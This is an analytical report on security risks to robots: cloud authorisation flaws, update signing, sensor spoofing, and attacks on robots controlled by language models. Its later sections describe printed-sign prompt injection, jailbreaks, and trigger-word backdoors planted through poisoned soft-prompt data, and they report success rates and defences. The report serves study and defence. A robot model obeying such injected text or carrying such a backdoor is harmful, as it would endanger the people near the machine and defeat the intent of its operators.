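UniBLEed, which Olivier Laflamme disclosed on 27 August 2026, affected the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's humanoid. Each robot had its own key, which avoided the error behind UniPwn. A nearby phone could request the key from the robot, but the key was encrypted and only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the service checked that the request came from a valid Unitree account but not that the account owned the robot, so any account holder could obtain the key to someone else's robot. Further errors in the robot's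 setup software then gave the attacker full control of the computer that moves it.

*Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a report in the Russian security magazine Xakep, says Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots. He also showed one infected G1 automatically attacking another, as had been predicted in 2025. The demonstration involved only two robots in one room, so it doesn't show how far an infection would spread through a warehouse where robots come and go, run different software versions or spend half the day switched off.

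Unitree has since added the missing ownership check. It did so between 1 July and 6 August, before the disclosure, according to Laflamme's timeline, quoted in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026). The repair stopped the automatic spread that Laflamme had demonstrated, which depended on the cloud service releasing the next robot's key. An intruder now needs the owner's account or a key obtained earlier. Keys that leaked before the repair remain useful until someone replaces them, so makers need a way to change a robot's key after sale.

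Accounts of the firmware repair differ. On 28 August The Hacker News could not confirm any fixed version, and on 2 September Xakep wrote that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems, without saying whether owners could install them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), published on 4 December by a British news site, cites Laflamme as saying that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, though he had not checked this himself. The later account probably reflects newer information, so owners should install the update, but they should not assume that it fixes every vulnerability. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists firmware up to 1.5.2 as affected.

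Shark's robot vacuums had an authorisation error on a larger scale. Each vacuum identifies itself to the cloud with a digital certificate. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* compares the intended design to a private inbox for each vacuum. But an attacker who took the certificate from one vacuum could send commands to others in the same Amazon cloud region, because the cloud's rules accepted a valid Shark certificate without limiting it to the vacuum it came from.

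The researcher, who uses the name tokay0, tested this on two vacuums he had bought. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., he also watched one region for 24 hours and saw over 1.5 million serial numbers, and about 674,000 of them gave replies linked to the command feature. This roughly indicates how many machines the flaw might have exposed, not how many were hacked. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

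He had reported the flaw to SharkNinja on 1 March, and Tom's Hardware found it still open when he published his method. He dates the repair to 20 July 2026. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) includes SharkNinja's statement that it has "completely addressed" the problem. SharkNinja could fix every vacuum at once, without owners installing anything, because the faulty rule was on its servers. Flaws in a robot's own firmware take much longer to disappear because some machines will miss the update.

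In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal accidentally discovered the same kind of error while building an app to drive his DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. He found that he could also control about 6,700 other vacuums around the world. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* attributes this to poor access controls on the server. Azdoufal reported the flaw to DJI instead of exploiting it.

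A lawnmower can do more harm than a vacuum because it has blades. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026), a summary in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, records that Makris steered Yarbo mowers from Germany and nearly ran over an editor of the news site The Verge in the United States. This was a demonstration, but distance offers much less protection when a stranger can steer a mower from another continent.

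Criminals do use this type of weakness. In November 2026 GL.iNet, which makes travel routers and devices for controlling computers remotely, found that an attacker had used its cloud service to install malware on some of its products. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that anyone who controlled one device could send forged messages to other devices whose identifiers they knew or guessed. This flaw is close to the Shark error.

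### The update channel

RAND, a US policy research institute, raises the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an AI-enabled adversary. It also thinks robot makers could reduce the risk by properly applying existing security practices. The most important practice for updates is signing them digitally.

Before releasing an update, the maker computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key. Every robot holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. The robot calculates the fingerprint of the file it receives and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If someone has changed even one character of the file, the check fails and the robot refuses the update. The robot should also refuse versions older than the one it is running, because an old update still has a valid signature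 and may contain a flaw the maker has since fixed.

Updates need a signature to prove who made them, even if they are encrypted to hide their contents from rivals and researchers. According to Paganini, researchers had broken Unitree's firmware encryption years before Laflamme began work. A proper signature check would still stop forged updates after such a break, as long as the private key remained secret.

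Secure start-up extends the check to software already on the machine. A small program in read-only memory verifies the signature of the next program before starting it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on until the whole system is running. This addresses a danger Makris described to IEEE Spectrum, that an intruder could hide a program in the robot's start-up routine and block new firmware without the owner noticing. But a robot that lets owners write their own routines has to store some code that the maker never signed. The Go2 flaw was in this kind of feature, so such routines need tight limits on what they can do.

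An update may also fail to remove an intruder. Hackaday reports that after the GL.iNet attack, a company that manages these devices found that upgrading without erasing the old settings also preserved password files and login keys. Owners of a hijacked robot may need to erase its settings and replace its keys as well as updating it.

Signatures don't protect robots from an intruder who steals the private key or inserts code into an update before the maker signs it, because every robot will accept the intruder's code as genuine. Makers can keep the key in dedicated hardware, require two people to approve a release, and send each update to a few machines first.

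### Suppliers

A robot maker writes only part of the software in its robots. The rest comes from chip makers, contractors and open-source projects, and the robot maker has often never examined it. One flaw in a popular component can therefore appear in machines from competing companies.

NJIT's *Critical Unpatched Flaw Leaves Hugging Face LeRobot Open to Unauthenticated RCE* reports that outsiders could run their own code, without logging in, through a flaw in LeRobot, an open-source robotics platform from the AI company Hugging Face. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3. The software accepted data in a format that can carry executable instructions, and did not first check whether the source was trustworthy. Teams that build on LeRobot inherit the flaw even if they don't know about it.

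Finding such flaws is getting faster and cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude models to examine ten TCP/IP stacks, the components that let devices communicate over a network. They confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, 66 of them new. Automated analysis took about ten hours and validation about 80, compared with roughly nine months of manual code analysis in an earlier project. The models cost at most about $2,300. These figures exclude the work of building the system. In a test, the system rediscovered only 33 of 82 known flaws, so it is a poor way to show that a component is safe, but it can still help an attacker, who needs only one working flaw.

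Some of the affected products no longer have a vendor to repair them. Robot makers can limit such problems by keeping a list of every component and its version, choosing suppliers who promise repairs for as long as the robot will be in use, and not connecting old components directly to the network.

### Keeping the radio away from the motors

UniBLEed began with a Bluetooth message. According to Xakep, the computer that Laflamme took over runs the camera, speaker and motors, so the intruder controlled the whole robot. Laflamme warned that someone could switch off collision detection on a machine weighing about 90 pounds (41 kilograms).

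Engineers can make a takeover much harder by putting communications and movement on separate computers. The communications computer handles Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, the phone app and the cloud. The movement computer has no radio and accepts only a short list of requests, such as walking to a certain point below a certain speed. It enforces its own limits on speed and force, and accepts only software with a valid signature, which it checks itself.

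An intruder who takes over the communications computer can still send the robot on any permitted walk, including into a room where it isn't wanted, but can't make it run or disable its collision detection. This protection works only if the connection between the computers is tightly restricted. Two computers on an open internal network, each accepting whatever the other sends, offer little more protection than one. One of Laflamme's two attacks needed only access to the G1's network. Separating the computers adds parts and makes updates more awkward, which probably explains why cheaper robots don't do it.

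Checking requests against rules doesn't protect against deception, because a false camera image or a misleading instruction can produce a dangerous request that the rules allow.

### What a database of robot flaws can tell

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known security flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they use. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the group's first analysis uses data up to 16 November. Of the 1,134 records the group assessed, 897 describe attacks over a network or from nearby, and only eight describe attacks that require someone to touch the hardware.

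For the 255 records specific to robots, the site gives these figures:

| Robot-specific records | Number | Share of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network with no login or user action | 167 | 65.5% |
| With confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| Judged capable of serious physical safety effects | 81 | 31.8% |

Even if all 127 fixes apply to flaws that need no login, at least 40 such flaws lack a confirmed fix. A factory owner would most like to know how many flaws are both easy to reach and physically dangerous, but that number can't be worked out from these figures. The 167 flaws that need no login and the 81 that are physically dangerous add up to 248, fewer than the 255 records, so the two groups might not overlap at all. It is also possible that all 81 fall within the 167.

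The figure of 81 is the group's own judgement and is not based on attacks that injured anyone. A flaw that gives control of a robot's computer doesn't always allow dangerous movement, and few researchers check whether it does. Alshammari, Kandula and colleagues found in *CPExploiter* that 76.3% of studies of cyber-attacks on drones only identified and confirmed the software flaw, without testing whether an attack could have a meaningful physical effect.

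VicOne, a security company, helped build the database and is also involved in running the group's events. Researchers behind VicOne's laboratory organise the group's "Robotic Hacking Village", according to the group's profile on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the programme "vendor-neutral", but its *As Robots Enter Critical Missions* advertises the company's products for assessing and monitoring robots. Because VicOne sells robot security, it benefits when robots look insecure. That is a good reason to want a second opinion on the 81, but little reason to doubt the count of public records, which outsiders can check.

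Published flaws are also a biased sample of all flaws. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A small team can just about afford a G1, which costs about $20,000, but few researchers can buy a driverless lorry to take apart. A company with no entries in the database may build secure machines, or machines that no outsider has examined. The half of the records without a confirmed fix will include some flaws that the maker repaired quietly. The percentages therefore don't measure the share of robots that a stranger could hijack.

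### Ten thousand machines

Suppose a company runs 10,000 delivery robots, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of a fault that makes it unsafe. If the faults are independent, the company can expect an average of one failure a day. Now suppose the robots instead share one security flaw, and each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attacker uses it against the whole fleet. The average is still one failure a day, but all 10,000 robots fail at once, about every 27 years.

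| | Independent faults | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation per day | 1 | 100 |
| Days without a failure | 37% | 99.99% |
| Ten or more failures on one day | About once in 25,000 years | About once in 27 years, and then 10,000 |
| Chance of five years without a failure | Practically zero | 83% |

When one flaw disables many machines together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A company that can recover 20 robots a day has ample staff for faults that occur independently, but it would need 500 days to recover 10,000 robots disabled by an attack on a flaw they share.

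The last row is the easiest to misread, because a company with the shared flaw will probably see a perfect record for five years and may conclude that its robots are safer than those of a rival that has a breakdown every day. Operating experience quickly reveals independent faults but hardly ever reveals shared flaws, so a maker has to look for shared flaws by examining what its machines have in common.

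Dividing the fleet limits how many robots one attack can disable. With ten groups of 1,000 robots that share nothing an attacker needs, an attack would come about every 2.7 years and disable 1,000 machines. The average is still one failure a day, but stranding 1,000 robots at once is far less serious than stranding 10,000. Such complete separation is hard to achieve. Separate keys limit the damage from a stolen key but don't protect against a flaw in code that all ten groups run, and maintaining ten versions of the software is expensive and invites new mistakes. Releasing updates in stages is a cheaper way to limit the damage. It works well against honest errors, but it works against an intruder only if they can't also change the release schedule.

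Assuming a constant daily chance of attack is a simplification, because an attack becomes far more likely in the weeks after somebody publishes a flaw. A company may therefore face most of its 27 years of risk in one month. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* recommends having a plan to keep an organisation running if it has to pull a whole fleet offline. Recorded Future sells security intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in such warnings, but the advice is still sound for a hospital or warehouse that depends on its robots.

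### Who breaks in

Most of the people who took control of robots in these cases were researchers, and one was a hobbyist with a game controller. They are overrepresented because they publish what they do. A thief would rather walk a $20,000 humanoid out of the building unnoticed, and a spy has even less reason to make it move. *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (Piacente, 2026) describes a study in which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1 sent status data to outside servers every five minutes without telling the operator. They also showed that an intruder could use the robot as a base for attacks on the network around it. An intruder doing this would want the robot to keep behaving normally.

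Some attackers interfere with physical equipment. TechRadar's *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* reports that more than 30 water systems in Minnesota lost control of equipment within two days in July 2026, with similar incidents in at least 12 states. The intruders reached the industrial controllers without using conventional software flaws. In earlier attacks, in 2023 and 2024, they had entered at least 75 controllers that had default passwords or none. These attacks are little guide to injuries from robots, because water pumps stay in place, but they are evidence against the idea that intruders only want data.

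AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one, are now among the intruders. Hackaday relays reports that attackers are believed to have used an AI-driven tool in a 2026 breach of an unclassified US intelligence network. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) describes an intruder that carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes on a decoy system run by Amazon's cloud division. The division judged, with only mild confidence, that the intruder was an autonomous agent. Neither intrusion reached a moving machine, and there appears to be no public report of an AI agent reaching one in a real attack. The DJI case comes closest of those above, but a person was behind it. Azdoufal, whom SlashGear describes as an engineer using AI, was building an app for his own vacuum and came upon the others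 by accident.

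## How false signals and instructions mislead a working machine

An attacker can make a machine dangerous without breaking into its computer. A fake radio signal, a laser aimed at a sensor or a printed note can give the software false information, which it then acts on as designed. Passwords, signed updates and unique keys don't prevent this, because the machine's own planner issues the dangerous command.

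### False satellite positions

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The signals are very faint when they reach the ground, and most civilian ones carry no proof of their origin. A nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming), which leaves the receiver with no position. It can also imitate them (spoofing), which is usually more dangerous because the machine keeps operating with a wrong position.

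A wrong position misleads a delivery robot in the same way as a knocked camera. If false signals shift its calculated position one metre away from the road, it steers one metre towards the road. The 2021 survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* describes an attack that takes a vehicle off its planned route in this way. In 2012, engineers at the University of Texas at Austin sent false signals to a small helicopter drone as it hovered. The signals indicated that it was climbing, so the autopilot descended, and a safety pilot had to take over before it hit the ground.

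Spoofing also happens outside research. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, a 2026 report from a security conference in Taiwan, relays a claim by VicOne's chief executive that false signals affected more than 800 flights at several Indian airports. The affected flights did not necessarily go off course. An airliner has pilots and other instruments to rely on, while a cheap drone may have little besides its receiver and a compass.

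### False laser returns

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) explains that lidar can be deceived because an attacker's laser reaches the same light detector as real reflections. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and the sensor times its round trip, so an echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds too early makes an object appear 15 metres too close. The attacker doesn't have to touch the sensor or alter its data, so the electronics detect nothing unusual.

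False light can make the software detect a wall that isn't there, so the vehicle brakes. It can also add noise that wipes out the reflections from a pedestrian, and the vehicle may then drive on. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, a false obstacle leads to braking when it appears close to the vehicle and stays there fairly steadily, and when the software gives lidar more weight than the other sensors.

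*A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) reports a case study on Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, in which a false obstacle brought a vehicle from 43 kilometres per hour to a standstill in one second. Most cars cannot brake that hard, at about 12 metres per second squared, so the figure is better evidence of the software's decision than of how a real car would respond. Gentler emergency braking can still throw a standing bus passenger to the floor.

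Aiming a laser from the roadside at a small sensor on a moving vehicle is difficult, and for years this was a good reason to doubt that such attacks mattered outside the laboratory. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a system that finds the lidar on a moving vehicle, tracks it and aims automatically. They also designed an attack that hides objects even from newer lidars, which mark their own pulses so that they can recognise the echoes. They tested object hiding on a real vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, at night on a closed private road with a licensed driver on board. The vehicle travelled at only 5 kilometres per hour to avoid damaging the site. A vehicle at that speed can stop almost at once, so the test doesn't show what would happen in traffic.

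Many vehicles also use lidar to estimate their position. The software compares each scan with a map or earlier scans and looks for the position where they match best. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) disrupted this matching on a moving vehicle by sending false returns from the roadside. The estimated position was wrong by more than 4.2 metres with all three of the common matching programs they tested. By their figures, a vehicle touches the lane line after drifting only 0.29 metres on a local road or 0.74 metres on a motorway.

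The 4.2 metres is an error in the estimated position, and a vehicle would leave its lane only if its controller acted on that error. Nagata and colleagues also assumed a vehicle that follows a fixed route, like a driverless bus, and finds its position by lidar alone. A bus that also used satellite signals and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and turning, might notice that its estimated position had jumped without a matching movement of the bus. The attack works best in open areas, where most of the landmarks lie in one direction, and is harder on a street with buildings on all sides. The bus operator could therefore use the same analysis to find the vulnerable stretches of a route and equip the bus for them.

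### Altered objects

An attacker needs no electronics to change an object that the camera will see. In 2018, researchers showed that patterns stuck on a stop sign could make image-recognition software misread it. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* also describes an experiment in which a vehicle's software mistook false traffic signs displayed by a projector for real ones.

*SoK* (2026), a review of robots that run on large AI models, describes a more recent example called FlyTrap, an umbrella with a pattern that distorts the visual cues a drone uses to follow a person. The drone comes closer than it should to the person holding the umbrella. Its following distance is a safety measure, because its rotors can cut anyone within reach.

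Results for one product often don't apply to another. daily.dev summarises research on sign recognition in commercial cars, in which some academic attacks succeeded every time against one function of one system but did not generalise. One reason was that commercial systems keep recognised signs in memory. If a car has already recognised a stop sign from a distance, hiding the sign a few metres later has no effect. A high success rate against a laboratory model, or a low one against a single car, is therefore weak evidence about other cars on sale.

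### From words to movement

Robots use language models in two main ways. A model used as a planner turns an instruction and a camera image into a list of steps, such as finding an apple, picking it up and putting it on a board, and conventional control software carries out each step. A vision-language-action model produces the movements itself. In one common design, engineers round each part of a movement, such as how far the gripper shifts to the left, to one of a fixed set of values. The model then picks the next value much as a chatbot picks the next word.

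*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) writes the first kind of model as y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p)), where I is the camera image and p is the instruction. The functions f_v and f_t turn these into numbers in a shared format, and the language model f_l uses both to produce the answer y. The owner's order enters through p and a note on the table enters through I, but both reach f_l as the same kind of numbers, and nothing in the formula marks which is the order. The model can tell them apart only through patterns it learned in training, and that training also taught it to follow instructions.

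The first well-known attacks came through the robot's normal channel for instructions. RoboPAIR and BadRobot, both from 2024 and summarised in *AuthGuard-R* (2026), showed that carefully worded requests could get robots controlled by language models to attempt harmful actions. RoboPAIR automated the search for effective wording, both with full knowledge of the model and with access only to its replies. BadRobot assembled requests for harmful physical actions and showed that models might carry them out. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies, so the success rates are out of date, but the studies established that a chatbot's training to refuse harmful requests did not reliably carry over to a robot.

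### Notes and signs

An attacker who can't speak to a robot can leave text where its camera will see it, a method called indirect prompt injection. Burbano and colleagues tested this with a small robotic car. A second vehicle blocked its way, so the correct command was to stop. Without a misleading sign, GPT-4o wrongly gave the command to proceed in 4.3% of cases. This rose to 87.8% with a printed sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with the sign to one side. For InternVL, an open model, the rate rose from 17.4% without a sign to 54.3% with the sign on the vehicle and 42.1% with it to one side. The tests used photographs taken from varied positions and in varied light, so the percentages mainly measure wrong commands and don't count collisions.

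In one case, GPT-4o's written explanation included the risk of a collision if the car moved forward, but then used the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. The model had detected the hazard, so a better camera would not have helped. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so people nearby may not be able to read the instructions. In a flight simulator, a drone making emergency landings always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris, but adding a sign to the debris-covered roof diverted it there in 92% of landings.

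For these results, Burbano and colleagues used a program to search for the best wording and colours. They assumed that the attacker knew the robot's task and standing instructions and could test signs on the model beforehand. Simpler signs often failed. In the landing task, the right wording in plain black and white succeeded in 25.5% of cases, compared with 72.8% with optimised colours.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested ordinary printed notes that had not been through such a search. They photographed a real table with a robot arm, plastic fruit and vegetables, and three coloured baskets, then asked three models to plan where the arm should put a piece of fruit. They tested each model ten times on every combination of 21 notes (20 misleading and one harmless), three layouts and three wordings of the order, for a total of 5,670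 trials. The misleading notes changed the plan as intended in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B, while the harmless note never did.

The kind of note mattered far more than the layout. Notes that only labelled a basket never worked. Notes written as if they came from the system, the operator or a safety procedure worked best, succeeding in 57 to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini. The notes succeeded more often with these two models when the robot's order was more detailed. When the order spelled out the sorting rule, the overall success rate with Gemini rose to 41.2%, apparently because there was then a rule for the notes to change.

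The model's explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of the successful attacks, so the attack usually worked because the model gave the note priority over the order. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute the low success rate against Qwen to inattention to text, and write that it complied whenever it mentioned a note. That explanation is doubtful, because they also report that Qwen explicitly rejected the note in 20.2% of the failed attacks against it. No arm moved in any of these trials, and the worst outcome was fruit in the wrong basket. Newer models already existed when the study appeared, so the rates for current robots could be lower or higher.

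### The knife, the toy hand and the trigger word

In October 2026, the technology writer John Koetsier described a hacked humanoid that stabbed a "human" hand in a test. His news item, *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, reported on work that researchers at Binghamton University in New York State presented at IROS, a large robotics conference. The robot in the underlying paper, *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), was a UR5e factory arm with a gripper on a wheeled Segway base, not a humanoid, and both the knife and the hand were toys.

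A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and later activates with a chosen trigger word. Many robots share a large language model on a central server and adapt it to their own work with a small set of extra learned numbers, called a soft prompt. Al Nahian and colleagues poisoned part of the data used to train the soft prompt, typically about a tenth, without changing the large model. When the trigger word was absent, the robot planned household tasks about as well as before. When a request to serve an apple included the trigger word, the robot planned to put the apple on the board, fetch the knife and cut the hand instead of the apple.

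The attack succeeded in 97.3 to 100% of tests across seven small models, each with at most about 8 billion parameters. Koetsier reports this as a near-100% success rate. A test counted as a success when the model wrote a plan containing all the harmful steps. The physical evidence is much more limited, since *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* shows one harmful run and one harmless run on the real robot. The paper's claim that the threat "can be fatal" is reasonable for a strong arm holding a real knife, but the demonstration used a toy knife, so it can't confirm the claim.

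The attack requires someone to supply poisoned data or control the training, and someone to later put the trigger word into an instruction. The robot must also be able to perform the harmful action. Many robot developers use training data from strangers, which makes the first requirement easier to meet. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, showed that a few poisoned samples could let a trigger word disable a real pick-and-place robot, and pointed to the trust that people in open-source robotics place in community contributions. *TrapVLA* (2026) demonstrated a backdoor in which different trigger texts made a six-jointed arm fail in different ways chosen in advance.

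Al Nahian and colleagues found that a poorly made backdoor can activate by accident. When they planted ten triggers using older methods, ordinary words produced the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. Their own method reduced this to 2.5%. A poorly made backdoor is therefore more likely to hurt someone unintentionally, but testing is also more likely to reveal it.

### Two demonstrations on stage

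In 2026 VicOne showed an audience in Taiwan a robot dog that took a boxing pose when it saw a picture of a boxer and made a heart shape with its front legs when it saw one of a smiling woman. According to iThome, a researcher then covered the woman's picture with a conference flyer that had words about fighting and hostility in enlarged, bold type, and the dog began to punch.

This shows that printed text can change what a physical robot does, which the sorting study could not show. iThome doesn't report the number of trials, so we can't tell how often this happens. VicOne had also trained the dog's model itself, including the punch, so the flyer only had to switch the dog from one trained movement to another. VicOne has a commercial interest in raising such alarms, and the same article presents two of its partners in robot security. VicOne's chief executive warned that a newspaper advertisement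 could turn a household robot against a family, which goes well beyond what the dog did.

In a comparable demonstration at a Shanghai hacking event in 2025, researchers from Darknavy, a Chinese security company, used spoken commands to take over a Unitree humanoid robot and make it strike a dummy, according to press reports. The reports attribute the takeover to a flaw in the robot's built-in AI agent, so it was at least partly a break-in and not just a misleading instruction. Darknavy, too, benefits professionally when robots look insecure. Each demonstration shows what is possible under conditions the company chose, but neither provides a rate that an owner could use to estimate risk.

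### Why a harmless sentence can be dangerous

A filter for harmful wording doesn't detect a spill on the floor or who is in the room. "Put the kettle on the low table" is a safe order in an empty kitchen, but it can lead to a serious burn if a toddler is holding on to the edge of that table. The filter might also refuse a harmless order such as "stab the potato a few times", which is how people prepare potatoes for baking. *AuthGuard-R* describes an attack called Blindfold that exploits such filters by hiding an unsafe physical effect behind apparently harmless language.

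Ma and colleagues add that individually safe steps can be dangerous together. A robot might move a chair to the window, open the window to air the room and then leave. A small child can then climb up to the open window, but a filter that examines one request at a time will approve all three actions.

SafeAgentBench, first published in 2024, was designed to test whether models recognise such dangers. It gives language-model agents a mixture of ordinary and hazardous household tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulated home, and records which tasks they refuse and which they complete. The test counts both kinds of task because a robot that refused everything would be safe but useless. Even the most cautious agent refused only a small minority of the hazardous tasks when the researchers described them in detail. The agents ran on models that are now old, so these results do not show how the best robots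 of 2026 would perform.

Such scores also measure something narrower than safety. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), which studies injected instructions in the same simulator, notes that AI2-THOR does not simulate fire, injury or damage, so researchers have to infer the danger from the actions. Feng and colleagues want benchmarks in which each action changes the scene and the robot has to deal with the result. A test based on single photographs, like the fruit-sorting one, can't show whether a robot would notice its mistake halfway through and stop.

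### Comparing several sensors

A vehicle can check its sensors against one another, but its designers have to decide what it should do when the sensors disagree. Suppose, using invented figures, that each sensor misses 1% of real obstacles and reports an obstacle in 1% of empty scenes, and that these errors are independent.

| Rule for braking | Misses a real obstacle | Brakes for nothing | Attacker who controls one sensor |
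|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors reports an obstacle | 0.01% | 1.99% | Can force a stop |
| Both of two sensors report it | 1.99% | 0.01% | Can hide a person |
| At least two of three report it | 0.03% | 0.03% | Can't do either reliably |

With two sensors, designers can only choose which attack to allow. Stopping when either sensor reports an obstacle is usually safer for pedestrians, but it lets anyone with a suitable laser halt a bus in a tunnel. A third sensor solves this problem unless an attacker can deceive two of the three. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* suggests fitting several lidars so that an attacker has to deceive them all at once, but one attack may reach every lidar of the same type on the same roof. A lidar, a camera and a radar are harder to deceive together because they respond to different signals.

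Vehicles can also compare scans with each other. An attacker can usually target only one vehicle at a time, so scans from neighbouring vehicles reveal the false points. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) use this approach in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*. Their method identified each type of attack correctly, but only in simulation. It cannot help a vehicle with no others nearby, and an intruder could insert false reports through the radio link between vehicles.

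Comparing sensor readings doesn't protect a machine against a misleading printed sign. The sign is real, so the camera and lidar readings match, and the error arises only when the model interprets the words.

### Checking who gives the order

A household robot can be set to accept orders only from the people it lives with, and a factory robot only from staff with a login. Burbano and colleagues argue that this works where designers can list everyone entitled to give orders, but not in public streets and disaster zones. A driverless car has to obey a road worker's hand-held sign, even though it has never encountered the worker and the worker has no cryptographic key. Authentication also fails against a backdoor, because a real owner can say the trigger word without knowing what it does.

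One partial solution is to let strangers make the machine more cautious but never less. Anyone's sign could slow or stop the car, but only its operator could cancel a stop or raise the speed limit. This rule would have kept the robotic car from obeying the sign to proceed, provided that software outside the language model enforced it. But if a robot stops for every warning, attackers can easily strand it in front of an ambulance. *AuthGuard-R* describes attacks that use false but plausible warnings to keep a robot stopped or distracted, and in the fruit-sorting study, notes posing as safety instructions were among the most effective.

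Designers can also tell the model to ignore text in its surroundings, or hide that text from it. Samarakoon and colleagues tried both. They also tried calling the same model a second time to check whether the plan matched the order. The table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
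| Second call to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Text covered before the model sees the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering the text is probably the best option for a robot that sorts fruit, but a robot that fetches medicine needs to read the label on the bottle, and a car needs to read road signs. The instruction to ignore text has the same drawback and is less reliable. Even with that instruction, GPT-4o followed two of the notes every time when the order included the sorting rule.

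### Checking the planned action

Because wording is a poor guide to danger, Feng and colleagues propose also checking planned actions against physical constraints. In the knife demonstration, a rule that the robot may cut only food would have rejected the last step of the plan, whatever word had triggered it. The rule needs no list of harmful phrases and works equally well whether the cause is an attacker, a backdoor or an honest mistake. Engineers can apply the same idea at a lower level by filtering the movement commands themselves.

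The checker must not depend on any part of the system that the attacker has misled. In some trials, the second call to the same model failed because it received the same note as the planner. A separate checker can fail in the same way if it shares the planner's sensors. If false laser noise hides a pedestrian, a path straight through her passes every collision test because the map shows an empty road. Likewise, the rule to cut only food fails if the camera software labels a hand as a carrot.

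A checker can also approve a plan that is physically safe but wrong. Putting medicine in the wrong patient's tray involves no excessive speed or force, and the injury comes hours later. To catch that error, the checker needs data on the medication order and the patient as well as the geometry of the room. For the hand on the cutting board, the robot can at least use a measurement that neither a note nor a laser can change, such as the force in the arm's joints, and stop when it meets resistance. That helps with a blunt gripper, but a sharp knife can cut skin before the force is large enough to detect.

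## Finding hazards and limiting speed, force and reach

Engineers use a risk assessment to decide what protection a machine needs. They work out how the machine could hurt someone, estimate how serious and how likely each injury is, and reduce the risk until what remains is acceptable. They do this before the machine goes into service, so the resulting limits on speed, force and reach are already in place if a sensor fails or an intruder takes control of it.

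### From intended use to remaining risk

*Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) describes a small factory cell where a robot arm carries parts between a shared hand-over area and a spot-welding machine. An operator sits outside the cell and exchanges the parts. One side of the cell is open, so staff can walk in while the arm is working.

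The assessment starts with the intended use, which here is welding parts that the operator supplies. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as reaching in to straighten a crooked part before the arm has stopped.

Gleirscher and colleagues use a 1986 classification that divides hazards into impact hazards and trapping hazards. Impact hazards include an arm that swings too far or drops a part, while trapping hazards occur where the arm can pin someone against a fixed object. The welding machine's sparks can also burn people. Engineers can deal with a hazard by changing the machine or by keeping people away from it.

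They then rate each hazard by severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding injury. ISO 13849, an international standard for the parts of a machine's controls that protect people, includes an example method for assigning one of five Performance Levels, from *a* (least demanding) to *e*. The rating starts at *a* and goes up two levels if the injury could be permanent, one if people are exposed often or for long, and one if they could hardly get out of the way. The welding arm could cause a permanent injury, and the operator works beside it all day. A protective stop for the arm therefore needs level *d* if she can see the arm coming and step back, and *e* if she can't.

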